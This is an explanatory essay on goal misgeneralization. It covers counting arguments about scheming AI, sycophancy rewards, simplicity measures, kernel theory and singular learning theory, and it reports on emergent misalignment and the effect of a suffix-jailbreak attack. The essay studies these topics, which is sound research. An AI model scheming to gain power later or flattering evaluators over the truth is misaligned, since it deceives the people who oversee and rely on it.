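There is some evidence that a model's existing concepts help it learn the intended behavior. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, conjecture that a pretrained model can correct errors in its feedback when its concepts make the intended behavior the simplest fit. They cite experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels made fewer mistakes than the weaker model, and did better still after some extra training on unlabeled material related to the task.

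The strong model also copied some of the mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect this when errors follow a simple pattern, such as always agreeing with the user. In one of their own experiments, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for objecting and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing. If the rewards for agreeing were evenly spread, honesty and flattery earned the same reward on average. After ordinary training, the model was right only about half the time, no better than before. In another version, the training prompts stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the test prompts put this at 0%. Average accuracy rose to 74%, although three of the nine runs failed to improve. The model could evidently do the sums, but this ability wasn't enough to make it report them honestly.

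Accurate feedback wouldn't remove the problem. Friedl and colleagues point out that if every label is correct, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator would say" both fit the training data. A model with a concept of truth probably also has a concept of what evaluators would say, so it can encode either goal by pointing to a concept it already has, which adds little complexity. This removes a disadvantage of the intended goal but doesn't give it an advantage over this proxy.

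### Counting goals

Carlsmith calls an AI system a "schemer" if it does well in training as a way to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. A system that does well without scheming has to want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips or staples, because it would collect coins in training anyway. The counting argument is that many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

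Carlsmith doubts the last step, which treats individual goals as equally likely. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat Mexican. Even if schemers' goals outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, 100 steps of gradient descent could make up the difference if each step halved the possibilities. A large training run may have over a million steps. Carlsmith relies on a looser version of the argument, that scheming should be taken seriously because there are many routes to it, and puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a system somewhat better than humans and trained with standard methods.

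Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning implies that networks will always overfit, fitting their training examples but failing on new ones. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁸ functions fit the examples. Nearly all of these get most other problems wrong, but the network learned to add. Researchers have produced networks that overfit by rewarding failure on new data, but ordinary training doesn't find them. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat all the possibilities as equally likely, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

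The addition example is a good reason not to count all functions equally, but it is much weaker evidence that networks learn the intended goal. A network that adds correctly only on its training problems has to distinguish them from the rest, and listing 992 problems out of 100 million takes about 18,000 bits. Neither the rule for addition nor "go to the corner" needs such a list. A preference for short descriptions could therefore be strong enough to prevent overfitting and still favor "go to the corner" over the intended goal.

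### What to count

One reply to Belrose and Pope is to count parameter settings instead of functions. Suppose a network is n bits of memory and follows a rule whenever k of those bits have particular values. The other n − k bits can be anything, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ settings produce the rule, a share of 2⁻ᵏ. Counting settings equally is therefore the same as favoring short rules, those that fix few bits. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin" and says that neither predicts overfitting.

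Byrnes still thinks that counting possible goals supports the original worry. A program that contains only "the goal is", and then reads whatever happens to be in memory, is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, but it will almost certainly end up with a goal nobody intended. The argument requires a system that would behave well in training whatever its goal, because it understood that doing so would serve that goal later. Byrnes assumes this of very powerful systems but not of the agents in CoinRun. A mouse with a random goal would earn little reward, and training would change it.

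Real networks don't store a goal in its own slot of memory, and nobody seems to have counted the parameter settings that lead to each goal in a large network. Without such a count, the answer depends on what we choose to treat as equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the ambiguity of a "random goal" to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it depends on how we pick the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint along a random radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint anywhere in the circle.

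A commenter replied that goals friendly to humans would be rare in almost any space of possibilities unless someone added a lot of specific information. That may be true, but training does add a lot of it. The post's author answered that most DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution readily produces animals with legs.

### Corner and cheese in two vocabularies

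Weighting goals by description length doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the length depends on the language. Suppose we describe the mouse's goal in one of two languages, each with 16 words, so every word takes 4 bits. One has words for coordinates and colors, and the other for objects and directions. The cheese is yellow with black holes, and the corner is the top-left square of the maze.

| Goal | Coordinates and colors | Objects and directions |
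|---|---|---|
| Corner | "go-to 1 1": 12 bits | "go-to square with nothing above nothing left": 28 bits |
| Cheese | "go-to square with yellow and black": 24 bits | "go-to cheese": 8 bits |
| Odds if probability is 2⁻ᵏ | 4,096 to 1 for the corner | About a million to 1 for the cheese |

Both languages can express both goals, so someone who said that the mouse would learn the simplest goal could predict either one.

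Theorists often play this problem down by citing the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

|K_A(g) − K_B(g)| ≤ c for every g,

where K_A(g) and K_B(g) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of g in each language. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between them. In the table, each goal's length changes by 16 bits, so c would have to be at least 16. The corner is only 12 bits shorter than the cheese in the first language, so the theorem allows the order to reverse. To rule out a reversal, the difference would have to be greater than 2c, and translating between real programming languages can take thousands of bits.

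For any two fixed languages, the constant matters less as the data gets longer, because the difference in description length per symbol shrinks to zero. But for any particular sequence, Sterkenburg notes, the difference between two choices of language "can be literally anything". Goals like the mouse's have short descriptions, so the choice of language can easily determine which goal counts as simpler.

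We therefore need to know which features the network's own representation makes easy to use before we can predict its goal from a preference for simplicity. We can't infer this from the fact that "cheese" is one word in English. It is hard to know in advance for a mouse trained from scratch, because the network develops its representation during the same training that gives it a goal. A language model already has a representation before fine-tuning begins, so researchers can examine it first.

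### Measuring what is simple for a network

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, provide a way to measure how easily a feature can be extracted from a model's activations. Researchers train a small classifier to detect the feature from the activations, then calculate how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The easier the feature is to extract, the fewer bits this takes. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found that how easy a misleading feature was to extract before fine-tuning, together with how much of the fine-tuning data counted against it, predicted whether the fine-tuned model would rely on it.

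*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the same holds when the model learns from rewards. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews positively if the prompt contained a target feature and negatively if it didn't. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the misleading feature was the word "review" before the rating. During training, prompts had either both features or neither. When tested on prompts with only one of them, the model earned more reward on the tasks where the target was easier to extract relative to the misleading feature.

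They also added training prompts that had the misleading feature without the target. When the target was easiest to extract, the model stopped following the misleading feature without any of these prompts. For three progressively harder targets, the prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data. Some proxies in the mazes and CoinRun levels also needed far more contrary evidence than others, but here a measurement taken before fine-tuning ranked the cases correctly.

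Four cases is a small sample, and models that ignored the misleading feature didn't always use the right one. For most of the harder targets, the models still did badly on prompts that had only the target. Cruz and colleagues also considered only one misleading feature at a time and left out runs in which training had clearly failed.

More importantly, the features in these experiments were cues for which kind of text to write, not things for the model to pursue. Carlsmith's argument about pointers depends on how many bits it takes to make a network pursue one concept instead of another, which nobody seems to have measured. That quantity could be quite different from how easy the concept is to extract. For example, the channels that tracked the cheese in Mini and colleagues' maze network seemed to record its location rather than a desire for it.

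## What do gradient descent and kernel theory predict when two features fit equally well?

A linear model multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results. When two features fit the training data equally well, we can calculate exactly how much weight gradient descent will give to each. Kernel theory extends this calculation to some neural networks, including some language models during fine-tuning.

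### The least-norm solution

Suppose the mouse reaches a fork and the model receives two features as input. Feature one measures how strongly the picture indicates the direction of the corner, and feature two measures the same for the cheese. In training, both always indicate the same branch. Feature one is always 3, feature two is always 1 because the cheese is less conspicuous, and the target score is 1. A positive score sends the mouse towards the corner.

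Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. If we move the cheese to the other branch, the input becomes (3, −1) and the score becomes 3w₁ − w₂ = 1 − 2w₂. The training data don't constrain w₂, so the score could be anything.

Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the training input (3, 1) to the weights, so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 3 to 1. The only weights in that ratio that fit the training data are w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, which also have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit. They give the new input a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the mouse goes to the corner.

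The loss has no term that favors small weights. The preference for them comes from the optimizer and the parametrization, and researchers call it implicit regularization. A different parametrization can change it. Suppose each weight is the square of a parameter, which makes the model a very simple two-layer network. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to its current size as well as to its feature, so the ratio of the stronger feature's weight to the weaker one's keeps growing during training. If both weights start at 0.001, they end at about 0.331 and 0.007. Smaller starting values bring the result closer to 1/3 and 0, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. That solution scores 1 on the new input.

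Both models favour the stronger feature, but the first combines the two cues while the second ignores the cheese. We could tell them apart by making the cheese very conspicuous. On the input (3, −10), the first model scores −0.1 and turns towards the cheese, while the second still scores 1. Mini and colleagues' maze network behaved more like the first model, since it went for the cheese more often when the cheese looked close.

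These predictions depend on how the features are scaled and which weights training starts from. If we rescale feature two so that it equals 3 in training, both weights become 1/6 and the mouse has no preference when the cues conflict. With the original scaling, if training starts from weights of 0 and 0.5, perhaps because of an earlier task, it ends at 0.15 and 0.55. The score on (3, −1) is then −0.1, so the mouse goes to the cheese.

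### The maximum margin

Classifiers usually train with a loss that approaches zero as the scores grow but never reaches it. So if some linear model classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent keeps increasing the weights forever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights still converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to the least-norm result, since both identify one solution among infinitely many that fit.

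With (3, 1) as the only training input, the maximum-margin direction is also (3, 1), so the mouse goes to the corner again. This time the starting weights don't affect the direction the weights converge to, but convergence may take many steps. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the distance between the weights' direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

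*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the result to explain good test scores, because large margins provably help on new examples from the training distribution. The direction also determines the answer in mazes that never appear in training.

*Position* (2026) cites an extension to many deep networks, along with experiments in which the margin kept growing on handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs. But a deep network's margin depends on all its parameters, including the ones that compute its features, so we can't tell just from training increasing the margin whether the network will detect the cheese.

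### The neural tangent kernel

For a neural network we can ask how a training step on one input changes the output on another. Let f(x) be the output on input x, and let ∇f(x) list how much that output changes as each parameter increases. If the output on a training input xᵢ is too high by eᵢ, one small step of gradient descent changes the output on x by about

−η eᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

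and η is the step size. K is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, so that correcting one also moves the other.

If K stays the same throughout training, we can skip the training and calculate the result. For squared loss and a network whose outputs start at zero, it is

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where X stands for all the training inputs and y for their targets. In the two-feature model, ∇f(x) is just x, so K multiplies matching features and adds. The training input has a similarity of 9 + 1 = 10 with itself and 9 − 1 = 8 with the conflicting input. The formula gives 8/10 × 1 = 0.8, as before.

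The kernel also determines what the network learns first. We can break the training error into patterns, the eigenvectors of K(X, X), and each shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where λ is its eigenvalue. Suppose we add some mazes where the cheese is down the other branch, with a target of −1. Now only the weights 0 and 1 fit all the mazes, so the mouse must eventually learn to go to the cheese. The table shows how long this takes (the eigenvalues are averages per training maze).

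| Share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue | How many times slower the second pattern is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Never learned |
| 0.1% | 9.996 | 0.0036 | 2,800 |
| 1% | 9.96 | 0.036 | 280 |
| 10% | 9.66 | 0.34 | 29 |

The mouse quickly learns what most mazes have in common and only slowly learns to separate the cheese from the corner. If the cheese were as conspicuous as the corner, with both features equal to 3, the ratio for a 1% share would be 99 instead of 280. This might be another reason some proxies took far more contrary evidence to remove than others, but testing that would require the kernels of the actual agents.

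K provably stays constant in infinitely wide networks with a certain scaling of the random starting parameters, because there are so many parameters that each one barely has to move. Researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime. In narrower networks, or with other scalings or large steps, the gradients change during training, and K changes with them. The network is then learning new features, and the formula above no longer gives the right answer.

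### Calculating errors on a new distribution

Within the kernel regime, theorists can do what the classical bounds could not. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average error when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. They write the correct function as a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions φ_ρ, each with a coefficient a_ρ. After P training examples, the average learned function is

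f\*(x) = Σ [P η_ρ / (P η_ρ + κ)] a_ρ φ_ρ(x),

where η_ρ is the eigenvalue of φ_ρ and κ is a number that we can compute from the kernel and P. The fraction in brackets is the share of each component that the network has learned. The error on a new distribution then depends on how strongly that distribution brings out the parts not yet learned, which Canatar and colleagues record in an overlap matrix.

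They also show that if the training data never vary in some direction that matters, part of the error remains however much data there is. The mouse has this problem because every training input is a multiple of (3, 1), so the inputs never vary in the direction (1, −3). The model gives the conflicting input a score of 0.8 when the correct score is −1, and training on more such mazes wouldn't reduce this error of 1.8.

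In one experiment, Canatar and colleagues used 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines to search for the test distributions that would minimize or maximize the error. The errors of trained networks with 2,000 neurons per layer closely matched the calculated errors. Some test distributions that differed from the training distribution gave a lower error than the training distribution itself.

Calculating the error requires the test distribution, which designers may not know, but predicting f\* requires only the kernel and the training data. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, and its results apply to neural networks only in the kernel regime.

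Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime becomes linear far outside the training range, along any straight line leading away from the origin. Ordinary ReLU networks also became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range, with straight lines explaining over 99% of the variation in their outputs. A network trained on a quadratic function is therefore inaccurate outside the training range, even if it is accurate inside it.

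A maze with the cheese moved isn't far from the training data in this sense, because its pixels have the same range of values in a new combination. Xu and colleagues also prove a more relevant theorem, that if the correct function is linear and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, the network learns the function everywhere. In experiments, errors were much larger when the training data held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign. Xu and colleagues compare this to training on photographs where camels appear only in deserts. The mouse's training data also leave out some directions, so the theorem doesn't apply.

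### Availability against predictivity

The two-feature example assumed that we know how strong each cue is. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets where they could set the strength of each cue themselves. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They gave each example two hidden numbers, multiplied each by a chosen factor to make it more or less available, and mixed both into an input of 100 numbers. These factors would not change the predictions of the best possible classifier.

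When two features each predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, trained networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they could prefer the more available feature even when it was right less often. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colors both indicated the label, a standard image classifier relied more on the color of the larger shape.

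Hermann and colleagues also used several approximations to derive a rule from the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of aμ, where a is the availability factor and μ measures how far apart the feature's average values are for the two labels. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the weaker predictor once that feature's availability factor is about 24% larger than the other's. The rule doesn't predict the size of the resulting bias, and the availability factors in the experiments differed by as much as 64 times.

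They conclude that linear networks have no such bias, which seems to contradict the two-feature example, where a linear model clearly favored the stronger cue. But in their data, each hidden feature was wrong for some examples, and different features were often wrong on different examples, so the data were enough for a linear model to find the right weights whatever the scale. Our mouse gets no such data. Their theorem also doesn't measure the weight on each feature. It covers the narrower question of whether rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function, and in their linear case rescaling changes only the function's size.

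The effect also appears in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which the background usually matched the bird. The classifiers relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the type of bird. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, or removing the background's color improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted.

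Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculated availability from the kernel. A way of labeling the data is highly available if it lines up with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues. For bird photographs and for portraits sorted by hair color, the labels that a trained network followed were more available than the correct ones. But Lim and colleagues identified those labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions, so the method has explained the network's behavior but not yet predicted it. They also warn that a large eigenvalue doesn't always mean a large influence on the final network.

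### Fine-tuning as a weighted sum

Fine-tuning starts from features that a language model already has and may change its parameters only slightly, so it is a better candidate for kernel theory than training from scratch. Adding up the effects of all the steps gives

change in f(x) ≈ −η Σ eₜ K(x, xₜ),

where xₜ is the training example at step t and eₜ is the error on it. The change on a new input is a sum over the training examples, weighted by their similarity to it. This holds whether or not x resembles anything in the training distribution, so in principle it predicts how fine-tuning on one subject will affect another.

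Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the approximation on RoBERTa, a small language model, with 14 classification tasks and 16 or 64 training examples per label. The kernel calculation consistently performed about as well as real fine-tuning on 12 tasks. Similar performance can come from different behavior, so they also checked whether a linear approximation accounted for at least half of the improvement and whether the kernel stayed roughly constant. Eight tasks passed both checks, though they chose the cutoffs themselves.

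The kernel matched fine-tuning more closely when Malladi and colleagues phrased the task as something the model already knew how to do. For movie reviews, they added a sentence such as "It was ___" and let the model choose between "great" and "terrible". In a comparison on six tasks, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning without such a prompt, on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with one. They also prove that very wide networks stay in the kernel regime if pretraining has already nearly solved the task. This condition might not hold for the fine-tuning that worries safety researchers, which often teaches a model to do something it would normally avoid.

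More recent work partly supports the approximation. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel remains stable for sufficiently wide pretrained networks of the kind behind today's chatbots. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) includes an empirical check on LLaMA-3-8B, which is far larger than RoBERTa. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with a penalty for moving away from its pretrained parameters. On a movie-review task, the gap between the real outputs and the straight-line approximation was 1.7 with the strongest penalty, 3.4 with the weakest and 2.8 with none, so the gap did not shrink steadily as the penalty increased. A kernel computed from 32 examples before training also gave some indication of the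 fine-tuned model's accuracy, but only on ordinary test data.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing predictions about unfamiliar inputs. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure program, the insecure program's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model (chance is 50%). The comparison used the fine-tuned models and their own harmful answers, so nobody could have made it before the fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) try to predict the same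 effect with a measure of distance instead.

In another experiment, Reddy and colleagues used gradients to forecast the effect of removing training data. They computed gradients for 939,343 ordinary fine-tuning examples with a small Qwen model, removed the 20% most similar to a set of unsafe answers, and fine-tuned three other models on the rest. They then tested an attack that adds a specially chosen string of characters to harmful requests. Compared with fine-tuning on all the data, the attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for another Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model, and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model. Removing the 20% that an AI judge rated least safe made little difference. Gradient similarity therefore predicted the direction of the change on inputs quite unlike most of the training data, but the experiment didn't test whether the weighted sum predicts its size.

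For language models, the sum also has to account for how making one answer more likely makes others less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) adds a separate term for this.

### When the features are not given

Kernel theory can make precise predictions about new situations, but only if the kernel is known and stays nearly constant during training. Very wide networks meet both conditions, because their kernel barely changes and we can compute it from the architecture before training. We could use the kernel to calculate how similar a maze with the cheese moved is to each training maze, and from that forecast which way such a network would turn.

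The agents in the goal misgeneralization experiments probably don't meet this condition. Infinitely wide networks whose outputs start at zero have the same kernel and learn the same function for every random seed. If nothing in the architecture favors red over green, they should also give equal weight to the red and green parts of yellow. Yet some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents strongly preferred one of the two colors. This suggests that the agents learned their own features, though it isn't a clean test because the training levels also varied with the seed.

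Kernel theory does little to predict which features those will be. Measures of availability are meant to identify them, but *Sometimes less is more* notes that availability is hard to define uniquely. As with simplicity, one definition might rank the cheese above the corner while another ranks the corner above the cheese.

The formulas assume fixed training examples with fixed targets, but in reinforcement learning an agent's behavior determines what it sees next. A mouse that starts out slightly inclined towards the corner collects different experience from one that wanders. To predict the mouse's goal, we would have to calculate how the kernel and the data change together.

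## What does singular learning theory predict when two solutions fit equally well?

Singular learning theory doesn't assume that a network keeps the features it started with, which is the case where kernel theory works best. It models training as Bayesian inference over the network's parameters and compares two solutions by how much of parameter space each one occupies. If a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse both fit the training mazes, the theory predicts which becomes more probable as the data accumulate.

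### The room around a solution

A statistical model is regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction around the best setting. Otherwise it is singular, as neural networks nearly always are.

Suppose a model multiplies its input x by two parameters, a and b, and the right output is always 0. If either parameter is 0, the other can be anything, so the best settings form a cross. When x² averages 1, the loss is a²b², which *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses as an example. A regular two-parameter model, whose best setting is a single point, might have the loss a² + b². If a and b range from −1 to 1 and any loss below 0.0001 is acceptable, the acceptable settings fill about 0.008% of the square in the regular model and 5.6% in the first model, which is singular.

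The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how this volume shrinks as we become stricter. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all the settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which matters much less. The regular model above has λ = 1 and the singular one has λ = 1/2. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so 2λ works as an effective number of parameters. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give another reading. Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify a setting that comes twice as close to the best loss.

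Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. Researchers estimate it by starting at the trained parameters, adding noise while gradient descent pulls the network back, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The loss rises less for solutions with a lower LLC.

### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner gives each parameter setting w a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nLₙ(w)), where n is the number of examples and Lₙ is the average loss on them. To compare two solutions, we add up the posterior in the region around each.

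Settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the solution's loss keep most of their weight, and the rest lose nearly all of it. The region's total weight is therefore roughly exp(−nL) × V(1/n), where L is the loss of the solution itself. Since V(1/n) is roughly n^(−λ), taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The solution with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe proved the exact version of the free energy formula, which has an extra log log n term and a random term that stays bounded as n, the number of training examples, grows.

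If solutions A and B have the same loss, the nL terms cancel and the odds of A over B are about n^(λ_B − λ_A). With 10,000 examples, if A's LLC is lower by 1, A is about 10,000 times as likely as B. The formula leaves out constant factors, including most of the effect of the prior, so it is unreliable when the LLC difference is small.

This is consistent with the earlier rule that data don't change the odds between two functions that both fit perfectly, because that rule assumes each parameter setting either fits or doesn't. Here a setting can fit almost perfectly, and more data gradually rule out these near misses. This happens faster for a solution with a high LLC.

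Now suppose that B has a lower loss than A but a higher LLC. The learner prefers A while n is small and B once n is large enough. The free energies are equal when

n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B).

A simple solution can therefore be more probable than a more accurate one for a while, then quite suddenly become less probable, because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy.

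### A mouse that learns in stages

Elliott and colleagues extended the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable expected reward and a policy's own. Each policy's weight is then proportional to its prior times exp(−n × estimated regret), where n is the number of episodes. The estimate can use episodes that other policies collected, as long as it counts each episode in proportion to how likely the policy being evaluated is to produce it.

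Elliott and colleagues' theorem requires that no episode can earn more than the best achievable average from its starting position. This holds if the environment has no randomness after the start and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails if an agent can get lucky, for example by winning a lottery. The policy must also be analytic in the parameters, a strict form of smoothness. Their own network uses ReLUs, which aren't analytic. For a solution that is only locally optimal, such as going to the corner when the cheese is sometimes elsewhere, the theorem also needs a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which must be checked case by case.

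The experiment used an 11 × 11 grid without inner walls. The cheese was in a random square in a fraction α of the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The table shows the stages for 25 random seeds with α = 0.6.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
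| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while the LLC rose, as the theory predicts for a learner that gives up simplicity to gain reward. The relationship between the two was significantly nonlinear, so the LLC wasn't just regret on another scale.

Measured by the LLC, heading for the corner was much simpler for the network than heading for the cheese, and this comparison doesn't depend on choosing a language to describe the two goals. But the LLC is a property of a parameter setting, not of a behavior, so two networks that behave alike can have quite different LLCs. In every run, the LLC declined during phase 3 although the policy barely changed, presumably because the network found a simpler way to do the same thing.

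The mice didn't always go through every stage either. They skipped phase 2 when α was 0.6 or 0.7 and later rewards counted for nearly as much as immediate ones. Elliott and colleagues used a formula based on α and the discount factor to predict when a mouse would enter phase 2, with errors of at most 9.1%. But they got the formula by fitting a line to the training runs, not from the LLC.

### How much data it takes to change the goal

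Going from phase 2 to phase 3 raises the LLC by about 202.5. Suppose going to the corner lowers the mouse's average reward by 0.01. The switch then happens when n / log n reaches 202.5 / 0.01 = 20,250, at about 252,000 episodes. If the reduction is only 0.0001, as when one maze in 10,000 has its cheese elsewhere, the switch takes about 35 million episodes.

If the cheese is always in the corner, the regret difference is zero and no amount of such data forces a switch. More data can even make the problem worse, because the odds of the corner-seeking solution keep growing with every maze as long as it has the lower LLC. Earlier bounds showed only that such data can't distinguish the two goals, but this formula predicts which one the learner will increasingly favor.

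The 202.5 in the example depends on the training distribution, although the example treats it as a constant. The LLC depends on how the loss changes around a solution, and the loss depends on the training distribution. Elliott and colleagues measured these values with the cheese in a random square 60% of the time. If the cheese were always in the corner, a cheese-seeking network could make many mistakes about other squares without losing any reward, so its LLC could be much lower. To use the formula, we would have to measure both LLCs again whenever the mix of mazes changes.

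### Two rules for brackets

Wang and Murfet used this dependence to look for training data that would make the learner prefer a particular solution.

Their task was to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. A sequence is correctly nested if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit all the training data, one that checks the nesting and one that only checks whether the numbers are equal. Accuracy on the left-out sequences shows which rule a network has learned. It is near 1 for a network that checks nesting, which rejects these sequences, and near 0 for one that only counts, which accepts them.

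Wang and Murfet started with 30 transformers that another team had trained, some of which followed each rule. They took 1,024 training sequences and estimated how giving each one more weight would change the LLC of either solution. They call this quantity a susceptibility. Two types of sequence stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. More of these should raise the LLC of the nesting rule.
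- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and their paths spend at least as long below the starting height as above it. More of these should raise the LLC of the counting rule.

Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding them doesn't give either rule an advantage in accuracy.

Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. On the original data, most networks learned to count, some learned to check the nesting, and mean accuracy on the left-out sequences was 0.310. When they replaced about a third of the negative examples with almost nested sequences, all 100 networks learned to count, and mean accuracy fell to 0.004. When they added almost equal sequences instead, mean accuracy rose to 0.497.

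The first result matches the theory well. The LLC rose a lot for networks that checked nesting and hardly changed for those that counted. In the second case, the researchers had expected the LLC of the counting networks to rise, but it fell for both kinds of network. Because it fell more for the networks that checked nesting, the difference between the two still moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may break down for changes this large.

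There is also a simpler explanation for both results. An almost nested sequence violates the nesting rule only in its last two brackets, so it does little to teach a network to notice bad nesting. An almost equal sequence often has a long stretch below the starting height, which makes the bad nesting obvious, while its count is off by only two. Someone considering how available each cue is might have predicted the same two shifts without measuring an LLC, but they would first have needed the idea of trying these sequences, which came from the susceptibilities.

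Wang and Murfet also used susceptibilities to make a small language model form a circuit for copying repeated text sooner, or to prevent it from forming one. That is less surprising, because they prevented it mostly by giving no weight to the repeated text from which the model would have learned to copy.

### Does a low LLC mean a simple function?

In an online debate among AI safety researchers, critics objected that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. The theory shows that a Bayesian learner ends up with low-LLC solutions, but not that these solutions compute functions people would call simple. Whether they do depends on the prior and the parameter-function map, and the critics say the theory explains neither.

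Their example is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both pass through the point (1, 1), and most people would call the first simpler. The model computes f(x) = 1 only when a product of five parameters equals exactly 1. To compute x⁴, it needs only θ₁ to equal 1 and the other coefficients to be zero, which can happen in many different ways. The critics conclude that x⁴ has the lower LLC, so this model is biased toward the more complex function.

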